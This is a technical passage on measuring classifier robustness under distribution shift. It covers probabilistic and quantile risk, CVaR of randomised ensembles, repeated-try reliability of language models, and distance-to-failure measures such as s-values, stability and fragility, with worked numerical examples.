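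A linear classifier helps to explain this. Suppose perturbed images are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε around a correctly classified image. Those beyond the decision boundary are misclassified. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. If the boundary is 0.042ε from the original image, only 1% of the ball lies beyond it, and at 0.086ε the share is one in a million. The original image therefore passes at a tolerance of 1% if its distance from the boundary is about 4% of what the fixed-limit test requires.

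Robey and colleagues prove a related result for a problem with two normally distributed classes. As the number of dimensions d grows, the lowest attainable error at any fixed positive tolerance approaches the lowest ordinary error, and the gap shrinks like 1/√d. A gap remains at zero tolerance. They regard the shrinking gap as an advantage, since a classifier can be robust to most perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy. It also limits the metric's usefulness, because linear classifiers with many inputs will score close to their ordinary error rates, and the metric will often rank them in much the same order as ordinary error does.

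The choice of metric can also determine which training method looks best. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, PRL reached 98.5% at a tolerance of 1%, and a standard adversarial method reached 98.3%. Against an adversary, PRL reached 26.0% and the adversarial method 94.5%. PRL's 0.2-point advantage is a reason to choose it only if the system is certain not to be attacked.

Checking a small tolerance takes many random draws. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of an image's perturbed versions, the image should fail at a tolerance of 1%. But with 100 draws, the image has about a 40% chance of producing at most one error and passing.

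### Learning the distribution of perturbations

The result depends on the distribution of perturbations, which the user seldom knows. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a photograph only when its brightness falls by more than 0.092. If brightness changes are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the classifier fails on 4% of the perturbed versions, so the photograph passes at a tolerance of 5%. If a new camera only darkens pictures, by up to 0.1, the classifier fails on 8%. If the camera always darkens them by between 0.08 and 0.1, it fails on 40%. All three distributions stay within the same permitted range, but a user who assumed the first would understate the risk under the other two.

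In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learn the distribution from data instead of assuming one. They represent it as a mixture of normal distributions and optimise the mixture to obtain a conservative (low) estimate of robustness. The mixture can be the same for every input or depend on the input. In experiments with four network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the estimates were lower than those under commonly used fixed distributions.

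Searching for an unfavourable distribution should lower the estimate, so a lower estimate does not by itself show that the learned perturbations resemble real ones. The search also makes the metric partly adversarial. If the distribution were unrestricted, the optimum for each image would put all the probability on a perturbation that causes an error, and the score would again be the fixed-limit worst case. In the brightness example, every picture would be darkened by exactly 0.1. The method stays between the two extremes only because the family of distributions is limited, and the estimate is conservative only relative to distributions in that family.

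### Quantile risk across environments

Random perturbations describe small changes to single inputs. Hospitals and cameras differ in many ways at once, and a user may have data from dozens of them. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat each such environment as a random draw from a distribution Q of environments. A classifier has some expected loss, or risk, in each one. The quantile risk at level α is the smallest value t for which

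the probability under Q that the risk is at most t is at least α.

Values of this α near 1 are strict, the opposite of the α in CVaR. Suppose ten hospitals are equally likely. Classifier 7 has error rates of 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 7%, 7%, 8%, 8%, 9% and 40% across them, and classifier 8 has an error rate of 12% at every hospital.

| | Classifier 7 | Classifier 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.1% | 12% |
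| α = 0.5 (median) | 7% | 12% |
| α = 0.9 | 9% | 12% |
| α = 1 (worst case) | 40% | 12% |

At α = 0.5, the score is the median error rate across environments, which can differ from the mean. At α = 1, it is the error rate in the worst environment that can occur. For values in between, a new hospital's error rate will be no higher than the score with probability at least α. The score doesn't measure how high the error rates are at the remaining hospitals. If classifier 7 were wrong on every case at the tenth hospital, its score at α = 0.9 would still be 9%, but its average error rate over the worst tenth of hospitals, a CVaR across environments, would rise from 40% to 100%.

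Eastwood and colleagues trained classifiers to minimise a quantile and tested them on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Each camera is an environment, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The figures are average losses per camera, not error rates.

| Loss on the test cameras | Average | Median | α = 0.9 | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
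| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile training, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training at α = 0.9 gave the lowest loss at that quantile, and training at α = 0.99 gave the lowest loss on the worst camera. Group DRO did worse than ERM in every column. But the last two columns depend on very few cameras, so small differences in them mean little.

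On a second dataset, of molecules, quantile training cut the worst environment's loss from 16.04 to 7.16 but barely changed the median. The environments average fewer than four molecules each, so a single confident mistake can determine the worst of the 43,793 test results. For two competing methods, the published quantiles on this dataset are identical to those on iWildCam, apparently because of a copying error, so ERM is the safer comparison.

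### Guarantees from a sample of environments

If the environments are independent draws from Q, a sample of them can give an upper confidence bound on the quantile risk. Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier at n randomly chosen hospitals, with enough patients at each to measure the error rate accurately, and the highest rate is 15%. If fewer than 90% of all hospitals had rates of 15% or less, the chance of seeing no higher rate in the sample would be below 0.9ⁿ. This is under 5% once n reaches 29, so the evaluator can then state with 95% confidence that the quantile risk at α = 0.9 is at most 15%. For α = 0.99, the same statement requires 299 hospitals. iWildCam's 48 test cameras would be enough to bound the 90% quantile this way, but not the 99% quantile.

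The assumption about Q is harder to satisfy than the sample size requirement. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that in the collection that includes iWildCam, test environments tend to be harder than training environments. They defend the approach by arguing that no classifier can generalise to arbitrary environments, a point that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats. A quantile does not measure risk in the kinds of hospital that Q leaves out, though a worst case over every imaginable hospital would be useless.

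Their experiment with coloured digits gives an example. Colour indicates the right class for 80% of the digits in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour therefore has error rates of 20%, 10% and 90%, and no quantile of the first two is close to the third. A classifier trained first with ERM and then at a high quantile nevertheless reached 71.4% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 27.9% for ERM alone. Training at a high quantile pushes the classifier towards equal risk in all environments. Here it can achieve that by using shape, which is right 75% of the time in each.

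Worst-group accuracy would have revealed the problem before the shift. Colour indicates the wrong class for about 15% of the training digits, and a classifier that uses only colour gets all of those wrong. An evaluator who suspected colour could have grouped the digits by colour and class and found an accuracy of zero in the worst groups, without seeing the third environment.

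## From 2021: tail error of classifiers that randomise

In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues kept the 0-1 loss and an adversary who can reweight individual examples. They avoided the equivalence theorem by making the classifier's predictions partly random.

A randomised classifier consists of several base models, each with a mixing weight. For each input, it picks one model at random, using the weights as probabilities, and returns that model's prediction. Its expected loss on an example is the total weight of the models that misclassify it, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The score is the CVaR of these expected losses.

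### Five models instead of one

In Zhai and colleagues' example, a model with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, because the worst tenth of the data consists entirely of its errors. If five models each have 90% accuracy and their errors never overlap, at least four are right on every example. A classifier that picks one of the five uniformly at random then has a 20% chance of error on half of the data and no chance of error on the rest.

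| α | CVaR of one model | CVaR of a random draw among five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% |

Their Proposition 2 states that if a randomised and a deterministic classifier have the same error rate e, the randomised one never has the higher CVaR. This follows from two upper limits on CVaR. The adversary's weights r average 1 and no expected loss exceeds 1, so the average of r × loss is at most 1. The weights also never exceed 1/α, so this average is at most 1/α times the average loss, or e/α. A deterministic classifier's CVaR always equals the smaller of these two limits. The CVaR of a randomised classifier is lower, unless the classifier is certain to be wrong on at least a fraction α of the examples or all the examples it can get wrong fit within such a fraction.

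A lower CVaR means little unless the average error is about the same. With two classes, a classifier that tosses a coin has an expected loss of ½ on every example, so its CVaR is 0.5 at every α. At α = 0.1, the model with 90% accuracy has a worse CVaR of 1. A developer could also lower that model's CVaR to 0.75 by reversing a random quarter of its answers, but this would triple its error rate to 30%.

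The coin is also a counterexample to a claim in a follow-up by some of the same researchers. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (Gupta, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) states that for two classes the Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest worst-case risk of all classifiers, including randomised ones, but its proof covers only deterministic answers. Suppose the more probable label is right 90% of the time for every input. An adversary with a Pearson radius of 9 can then raise the Bayes-optimal classifier's error rate from 10% to 100%, while the coin's stays at 50%.

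### Finding the models by boosting

To gain from randomising, a developer needs models that make different mistakes. Boosting produces them by training models one after another and giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *Linear Programming Boosting via Column Generation*, introduced a version called LPBoost, which recalculates the weights of all the models each time it adds one. Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Revisited*, describe the general procedure:

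1. Give all examples equal weight and train a model.
2. Solve a linear program for the best mixing weights of all the models so far.
3. Take new example weights from the same solution and train another model on them.
4. Stop when the new model does too little on the weighted examples to improve the mixture.

For CVaR, solving the linear program gives the mixing weights that minimise the average expected loss over the worst fraction α of examples. Solving its dual, which has the same optimal value, gives the example weights, within the usual CVaR cap, that maximise the lowest error among the models found so far.

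Suppose there are three examples and α = 1/3, so the score is the expected loss on the worst single example. The first model is wrong only on example 1, which gives a score of 1 and moves all the weight to that example. The second model is wrong only on example 2. An equal mixture of the two has a score of ½ and splits the weight between examples 1 and 2. Adding a third model that is wrong only on example 3, and mixing all three equally, lowers the score to 1/3 and makes the three weights equal. If every model the developer can train gets at least one example wrong, no further model can lower the score.

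LPBoost was originally designed to raise the lowest margins. With two classes, an example's margin is the weight of the models that are right minus the weight of those that are wrong, which equals 1 − 2 × expected loss, so raising the lowest margins lowers the highest expected losses. According to Akkerman and colleagues, an earlier method that considered only the lowest margin gave unstable results, and Demiriz and colleagues made it less sensitive to outliers by allowing some examples to fall below the target margin.

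Zhai and colleagues' α-AdaLPBoost likewise reweights the examples, trains base models and chooses the mixing weights with a linear program. Gupta and colleagues prove that for related algorithms the distance from the best attainable score shrinks like √(log n / T), where n is the number of training examples and T is the number of models. If the constant in this formula were 1, reaching a distance of 0.1 on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take more than 1,000 models. Gupta and colleagues trained at most five, so the theorem has little bearing on their experiments.

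### Results on four datasets

Zhai and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and COMPAS, a set of criminal records from which a model predicts who will reoffend. It had a lower CVaR than deterministic training methods but lost some average accuracy. Training also took longer because the method needs several models instead of one.

Part of this advantage comes from the metric. A deterministic classifier always has the highest CVaR possible for its error rate, so any mixture of equally accurate models that make different errors can beat it. Gupta and colleagues' experiments are a useful check because they report the error on the worst class, which does not put deterministic classifiers at this disadvantage. The ensemble in the table is the better of their two methods on CIFAR-10 and did not use class labels to define groups.

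| Error (%) | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.4 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 66.0 |
| AdaBoost, a standard boosting method | 12.0 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 72.2 |
| Single network trained on a Pearson ball | 11.3 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 65.9 |
| Ensemble trained on a Pearson ball | 10.9 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 63.8 |
| Larger single network, ERM | 8.3 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 64.0 |

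The ensemble's worst-class error is 1.3 and 2.1 points lower than the single network's with the same kind of robust training. A larger network with ordinary training does better in three of the four columns and about equally well in the fourth, though it is 10 to 15 times the size of one base model. On COMPAS, where the groups combine race and sex, the worst-group error is 32.5% for the ensemble and 32.6% for AdaBoost.

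### Drawing a model or taking a vote

In the example with five models, a majority vote is right on every input. The vote is deterministic, so the example is a better argument for combining models than for randomising. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with two classes, a majority vote makes no errors if a randomly drawn model has less than a 50% chance of error on every input.

Drawing a model at random can give a lower CVaR than a majority vote when there are examples that most of the models get wrong. Suppose all five models are right on 80% of the data, three are right on another 10%, and only two are right on the remaining 10%. The vote and the random draw both have an error rate of 10%. At α = 0.1, the vote has a CVaR of 1 and the draw has a CVaR of 0.6, because the draw sometimes picks one of the two models that are right. At α = 0.2, both have a CVaR of 0.5. With two classes, the vote's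 CVaR is never more than twice the draw's.

Drawing models at random also has an advantage only if the shift is independent of the draws. Once the models are drawn, each answer is either right or wrong, so an adversary who acts after that can raise the error rate as much as for a deterministic classifier. A change in a hospital's patients doesn't depend on the draws. If the new patients all resemble those that one of the five models gets wrong, a hospital that uses only that model will be wrong every time, while one that draws a model for each patient will be wrong 20% of the time. Drawing at random therefore helps if the hospital can't tell in advance which model will fail.

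However, the CVaR is the same if the hospital draws one model on the first day and keeps it. Before the draw, each patient's chance of error is still at most 20%. But after the draw the hospital has an ordinary deterministic classifier, and if it has drawn the wrong model, all the new patients get a wrong answer.

### Trying again

Zhai and colleagues warn that users of a randomised classifier could retry until they get the answer they want. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta raised this problem in 2019 in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. If a spam filter randomly blocks each copy of a message with a probability of 99%, a spammer can send hundreds of copies. The probability that at least one gets through is 63% for 100 copies and 95% for 300.

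If the data in the five-model example are spam messages, a single model lets 10% of them through, and resending the rest doesn't help the spammer. The random draw also lets 10% through on the first attempt, but a spammer who keeps resending can eventually get half of them through. The random draw is therefore much easier to defeat, even though its CVaR is much lower.

Cotter and colleagues suggest hashing the input to get a random-looking number and letting that number determine the answer. Identical inputs then always get the same answer, and average error rates over large groups stay nearly the same. But this makes the classifier deterministic, so the equivalence theorem applies again. In the five-model example, the CVaR at α = 0.1 returns to about 1.

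Hashing doesn't fully stop retries either, because a spammer can get a new number by adding a space to the message. Since any small change to the input gives a new number, two nearly identical people can also get different answers. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that in the worst case hashing treats similar people almost as inconsistently as tossing a coin for each. They propose a hash that tends to give similar inputs the same number, which preserves most of the original classifier's consistency. To use it, the developer has to define which inputs count as similar.

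### Spreading errors over more people

Spreading errors is arguably fairer even if their number stays the same. Suppose three employers screen the same applicants with the classifiers from the five-model example, each making its own random draws.

| | All use the same model | Each draws among five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Applicants misjudged by all three | 10% | 0.4% |
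| Applicants misjudged at least once | 10% | 24.4% |

Randomising nearly eliminates the group of people misclassified by every system, but more than doubles the number who suffer at least one error. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls failure by every system a person meets systemic failure, and divides its observed rate by the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. Here, 0.1% of applicants would be expected to fail three times, so the ratio is 100 for the shared model and 4 for the random draws. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that deployed models tend to fail the same people, and that improving individual models mostly did not reduce this.

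Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries when more people deserve something than can have it. In their view, a person with a slightly weaker claim to a kidney should still have some chance of getting it. They also argue that because predictions are uncertain, always giving the resource to the highest-ranked people repeats the same mistakes.

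They tried this on Swiss unemployment records, where the task was to assist the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for a year. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People in every model's top quarter received assistance, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many models had placed them in the top quarter. With random forests, the lottery allocated about a third of the places. The share of recipients who did stay unemployed was 64.1%, compared with 64.3% without a lottery.

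This drawback is very small, but the argument doesn't apply to every use of a classifier. Jain and colleagues say that randomising would be unfair in criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant separately and isn't sharing out a scarce good. Their objection applies to predicting reoffending, the task in COMPAS, one of the datasets on which Zhai and colleagues tested their method. A medical diagnosis isn't a scarce good either, and a patient has little reason to accept a random answer if a majority vote is more accurate.

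### Language models and repeated tries

A language model usually samples its answers, so it can succeed at a task on one try and fail on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026). The chance that all k succeed, called pass^k, is p^k (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). An evaluator calculates these for each task and then averages over tasks.

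Suppose one model always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, while another has an 80% chance on every task.

| | Always solves 80% of tasks | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in 20 tries | 80% | almost 100% |
| Success on all 20 tries | 80% | 1.2% |
| CVaR of the failure rate, α = 0.2 | 100% | 20% |

CVaR and pass^k rank the two models in opposite orders. Since p^k is never larger than p, a model that behaves the same way every time has the highest possible pass^k for its average success rate. It also has the highest possible CVaR. The second model is more useful if a user can check the answers and try again. When an agent's mistakes are hard to undo, as when it sends payments, the first is safer as long as someone knows which tasks it can do.

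The difference is large in practice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, but its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times in a row was only 17.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of 20 successes in a row, at 47.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked second, at 46.9%, although it ranked fifth on single tries, at 58.3%. If it had a 58.3% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 attempts. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it almost always completes.

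Twenty tries are too few to identify the tasks that a model can never do, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each try will fail all 20 about 12% of the time. Many evaluations use even fewer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that researchers often report only the success rate on one try, and too often estimate it from a single run.

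## From 2021: how large a shift a classifier withstands

Most of the scores so far require the user to decide how large a shift to allow. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, describe the same difficulty in older work on robust statistics, where one must choose a set of alternative models that covers the plausible ones. One can avoid this choice by fixing an unacceptable error rate and reporting the smallest shift that produces it. A hospital may not know whether to allow for a Pearson divergence of 0.5, but it can probably say that it would stop using a classifier that was wrong on 30% of its patients. The α* certificate described earlier works this way, measuring shift by the size of a subpopulation.

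### Why reversing the question is not enough

Let e be a classifier's ordinary error rate and t the unacceptable one. Then

distance to failure = the smallest D(q, p) over distributions q with an error rate of at least t.

Finding the distance to failure swaps the objective and constraint of the earlier worst-case problem. The worst-case error at radius δ is at least t exactly when the distance to failure is at most δ, so plotting either score gives the same curve with the axes swapped.

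The equivalence theorem in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* holds at every radius, so it carries over. For an adversary who can reweight single examples, the earlier two-coin formula gives a smallest Pearson divergence of

(t − e)²/(e(1 − e)),

which depends only on t and e. It falls as e rises and reaches zero when e = t, so it ranks classifiers by their error rates and ties those that already fail.

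The ranking can change if only the group proportions may shift. The table uses the three classifiers from the two-group example.

| Pearson distance to failure | Error rate | Any reweighting, t = 30% | Group proportions only, t = 30% | Group proportions only, t = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 10% | 0.444 | never fails | never fails |
| Classifier 2 | 10% | 0.444 | 1.78 | 0.018 |
| Classifier 3 | 15% | 0.176 | never fails | 0 |

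Classifier 2 reaches a 30% error rate when group B grows from 10% to half of the data. Changing the groups' proportions does not affect classifiers 1 and 3.

The user still has to choose the limit, and the last two columns show that this choice can change the ranking, just as the choice of radius did. Classifier 3 is better than classifier 2 if the limit is 30% but worse if it is 12%, because classifier 3 is already over 12%. The limit is easier to discuss with a doctor or a manager than the radius is.

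### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler introduced the s-value in 2021 to measure how easily a shift in the population could change the sign of a statistical result, for example by making a helpful drug harmful on average. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2023), in *Distributionally Robust and Generalizable Inference*, define it as

s = exp(−D),

where D is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence at which the sign changes. An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and one near 0 means that the sign is very stable.

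If the result is the average of some quantity X, then s is the smallest value that the average of exp(λX) takes over all numbers λ. One can estimate s by computing this average on the sample and searching for the λ that minimizes it. For results such as regression coefficients, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann use a linear approximation.

To apply this to a classifier, let X be the loss minus t. The average of X is negative as long as the error rate is acceptable. For a classifier with a 10% error rate and t = 30%, s is the minimum of

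0.9 exp(−0.3λ) + 0.1 exp(0.7λ),

which is 0.858. Both classifier 1 and classifier 2 get this value, so the plain s-value does not separate them.

The directional s-value lets only the distribution of a chosen variable E change and keeps everything else the same given E. In the formula, the average of X given E takes the place of X. If E is the group, classifier 2's s-value is the minimum of

0.9 exp(−0.25λ) + 0.1 exp(0.25λ),

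which is 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. Classifier 1 has an s-value of 0, since no change in proportions can make it fail. The directional version therefore does separate classifiers under the 0-1 loss, provided that E does not determine whether each answer is right.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann illustrate the s-value with a linear model that relates national savings rates to income, income growth and the shares of young and old people. They asked how far the distribution of the share of people under 15 would have to shift before that variable's coefficient changed sign, and found an s-value of 0.368. They then expressed actual shifts on the same scale, where smaller values mean larger shifts. The value for the United States in 2016 was 0.17, a larger shift than the one needed, so the sign might change there. The value for Mexico was 0.54, so a shift in that variable alone should not reverse the sign.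 The comparison does not cover changes in how much a country with a given age structure saves.

### Reversing a comparison between two models

A tiny change to the data can overturn a conclusion that rests on a narrow margin. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest share of votes whose removal would change which language model ranked first. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two models' answers, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough. Rankings from MT-bench were notably more robust, which they think is because it uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. Removing a fraction *a* of the data corresponds to an s-value of 1 − *a*, which is 0.99997 for Chatbot Arena.

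One can ask the same question about two classifiers. Suppose that only classifier A is wrong on a share a of the examples, that only classifier B is wrong on a larger share b, and that any example can be reweighted. By the s-value formula, the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence that makes their error rates equal is

−log(1 − (√b − √a)²).

If A has an error rate of 10% and B has 15%, the distance between them depends on how much their errors overlap. It is about 0.009 if they share errors on 5% of the data, and 0.051 if B gets everything wrong that A does. The distance uses information that the two error rates lack, but it describes a pair of classifiers and does not score either one individually.

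### The stability measure

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, use the divergence D itself, without the exponential, and call it stability. A higher value is better. They let the cost be any number, such as a prediction error or the total cost of delays in a queue, and compute

stability = the largest value over λ of λy − log(average of exp(λ × cost)),

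where y is the unacceptable average cost. Finding λ takes only a one-dimensional search.

In one experiment, the researchers simulated a server that handles three types of job, with costs that grow with the square of the waiting time. A neural network trained for this system had an average cost of 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple scheduling rule. At a threshold of about twice the network's average cost, the rule had slightly higher stability (0.236 compared with 0.225), and the gap widened at higher thresholds. When they simulated five specific shifts, such as a sudden rise in arrivals, the rule held up considerably better than the network.

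In the second experiment, the researchers trained three classifiers on 2015 data from a US health survey to predict whether a person on a low income had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They allowed only a set of core variables to shift, including health status, employment and home visits by health workers. They averaged the 0-1 loss among people with the same values of these variables and set the unacceptable error rate at 44%. The last column of the table gives the stability that the two-coin formula implies if any example can be reweighted.

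| | Test error | Stability, core variables shift | Stability, any reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.240 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.234 |

LightGBM would rank first under free reweighting, as it does on test error, but it ranks last under the restricted shift. Its accuracy did fall substantially on survey data from later years, up to 2018, while the other two models stayed stable. Namkoong and colleagues found that the model relied too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed greatly.

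The sizes of the gaps were less informative. The random forest scored much closer to LightGBM than to logistic regression, yet in later years it did about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The first stage of the estimation may also have contributed to the mismatch. They predicted the conditional risks with a second model and treated those predictions as exact, as the plug-in estimate of worst-subpopulation loss also does.

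*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) corrects for such first-stage errors in a closely related measure, the smallest change in people's characteristics that would overturn a claim about a policy's effect. Spini also suggests using the lower confidence limit, since an estimate that is too high overstates robustness. An evaluator could do the same with a classifier's conditional risk.

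### How much data the estimate needs

Estimating stability can require very large samples when costs have no upper limit. Namkoong and colleagues consider costs whose extreme values become rarer roughly like exp(−σ × cost), as in a gamma distribution with a shape parameter a between ½ and 1. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks like

n^(−min(1/2, a/(σy))),

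where n is the sample size. When a is close to 1, the average cost of such a gamma distribution is about 1/σ. For thresholds up to about twice the average, the error then shrinks at the usual rate, 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data. At four times the average, the rate is about n^(−1/4), and halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

This is because a high threshold requires a large λ, which lets a few rare, very high costs dominate the average of exp(λ × cost). If σ can also vary slightly between the distributions considered, no estimator's error is guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/log n.

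This warning applies to losses such as waiting times, but not to the 0-1 loss. The 0-1 loss never exceeds 1, so no single example can dominate the average. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of 1,000 test examples and t is 30%, the estimated stability under free reweighting is 0.154, with a standard error of about 0.02. When only some variables may shift, estimating the conditional risk is the harder problem.

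### Reweighting and moving inputs together

All the distances so far come from reweighting existing inputs, so they are infinite for a shift that introduces new ones. The perturbation analysis of Blanchet, Cui, Li and Liu (2024) combines reweighting with moving inputs, so one distance can cover changes in both the patient mix and the films.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Classifiers 4 and 5 from the Wasserstein example each misclassify one of ten inputs. The correctly classified inputs lie at a distance of 1 from an error for classifier 4 and 0.2 for classifier 5. Suppose that the adversary first moves inputs and then reweights them, that the size of the shift is the average distance moved plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and that t is 30%.

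| Lowest cost of a 30% error rate | Reweighting only | Moving only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 4 | 0.154 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| Classifier 5 | 0.154 | 0.040 | 0.036 |

The combined distance separates the two classifiers under the 0-1 loss because moving inputs adds much less to that distance for classifier 5. If the distance penalized movement heavily enough, the adversary would only reweight, and the classifiers would tie again.

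The user therefore has to choose a distance between inputs and decide how heavily to penalize movement relative to reweighting. Spini prefers the Kullback-Leibler divergence partly because it stays the same when a variable is converted to other units or replaced by its logarithm, whereas a Wasserstein distance generally changes.

### The fragility measure

Distance to failure describes one threshold and gives no indication of what happens beyond it. Robust satisficing, an approach from operations research, instead sets a target τ somewhat above the ordinary error rate and limits how fast the error may rise above it as the shift grows. The fragility is the smallest number k for which

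error under q ≤ τ + k × D(q, p)

holds for every distribution q. Lower is better. One can also calculate k as the largest value of (t − τ)/(distance to failure at t) over all error rates t above τ, so it combines the distances for every threshold.

For the Pearson divergence and moderate targets, the worst-case formulas give

k = V/(4(τ − e)),

where V is e(1 − e) if the adversary can reweight any example, and the variance σ² of the error rate between groups if only group proportions may shift. With a target of 20%, classifiers 1 and 2 both have a fragility of 0.225 under free reweighting. This version again ranks classifiers by their error rates. If only the group proportions may shift, classifier 1 has a fragility of 0 and classifier 2 has 0.056. Classifier 2's error rate is then at most 20% plus 5.6 points for each unit of Pearson divergence. At a divergence of 1.78 the bound is 30%, which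 is exact. At 9, where all the data come from group B, the bound is 71% although the true error rate is 55%.

The estimate is sensitive to noise when the target is close to the ordinary error rate. Suppose a classifier's measured error rate on 1,000 examples is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. At a target of 20%, its fragility under free reweighting could range from about 0.16 to 0.33. At a target of 12%, the upper end of the interval reaches the target, so there may be no finite k.

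### Judging whether a distance is large

A user who has measured a distance to failure still needs to know whether real shifts are that large. The most direct way to find out is to measure the divergence between populations already observed. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann cite a comparison of US national surveys in which exp(−D) averaged 0.86, which corresponds to a typical divergence of about 0.15. They advise allowing for a larger shift when applying survey results to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

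A shift that could single out the errors of classifiers 1 and 2 would need a divergence of slightly more than 0.15 to bring their error rates to 30%. If the shift could change only group proportions, it would need a divergence of 0.51 to bring classifier 2 to that rate. Comparing such divergences is fair only if they cover the same variables, because adding variables can increase a divergence but never reduce it.

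The new population's data usually lack some of the relevant variables. Spini faced this problem with an experiment that gave people in Oregon access to public health insurance. Census data for other states record age, education, race, sex and urban residence, but not the experiment's measure of health. The Kullback-Leibler divergence for all variables is the divergence for the recorded ones plus an average divergence for the rest. Spini therefore multiplies the recorded part by 1 + κ and reports results for κ = 0, 0.2 and 1. At κ = 1, the unrecorded variables contribute as much as the recorded ones.

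In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) provide some evidence on how large the unrecorded part tends to be. They analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. Adjusting for recorded differences between participants, such as age and education, did not reliably predict the results at another site. But when the researchers divided each shift by a suitable standard deviation, the remaining shift was usually no larger than the recorded one. This makes κ = 1 seem reasonably cautious but does not confirm it, because they did not measure either shift as a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

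If the pattern held for classifiers, an evaluator could use it to decide how much change in the error rate to allow for. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of every kind of patient, so its 0-1 loss has a standard deviation of 0.3. If a new hospital's patients differ from the old ones by 0.1 standard deviations on a typical recorded variable, the evaluator would allow for a change of 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percentage points, that the recorded variables cannot explain.

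A shift can also be measured by how easily someone would notice it. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) sets the size of a neighbourhood around the reference model so that a test between that model and any other in the neighbourhood would be wrong with at least a chosen probability. Spini similarly converts a Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, into the smallest sample that would reveal the shift. A test with a 5% false alarm rate needs roughly 3/D observations. The shift that makes classifier 2 fail has a D of 0.51, so a hospital that recorded each patient's group would notice it after about six patients.

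Detectability is a good guide to errors in the original data, since a shift that nobody could have noticed may already be present, but it is a poor guide to later shifts. In the chest X-ray example, a single film would almost always reveal a change of hospital, yet hospitals do adopt classifiers trained elsewhere. Past shifts are a better guide if the next one resembles them. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to sites that try to repeat the same study, and note that it may not hold if, for example, the first study is on university students and the second is on middle-aged people.
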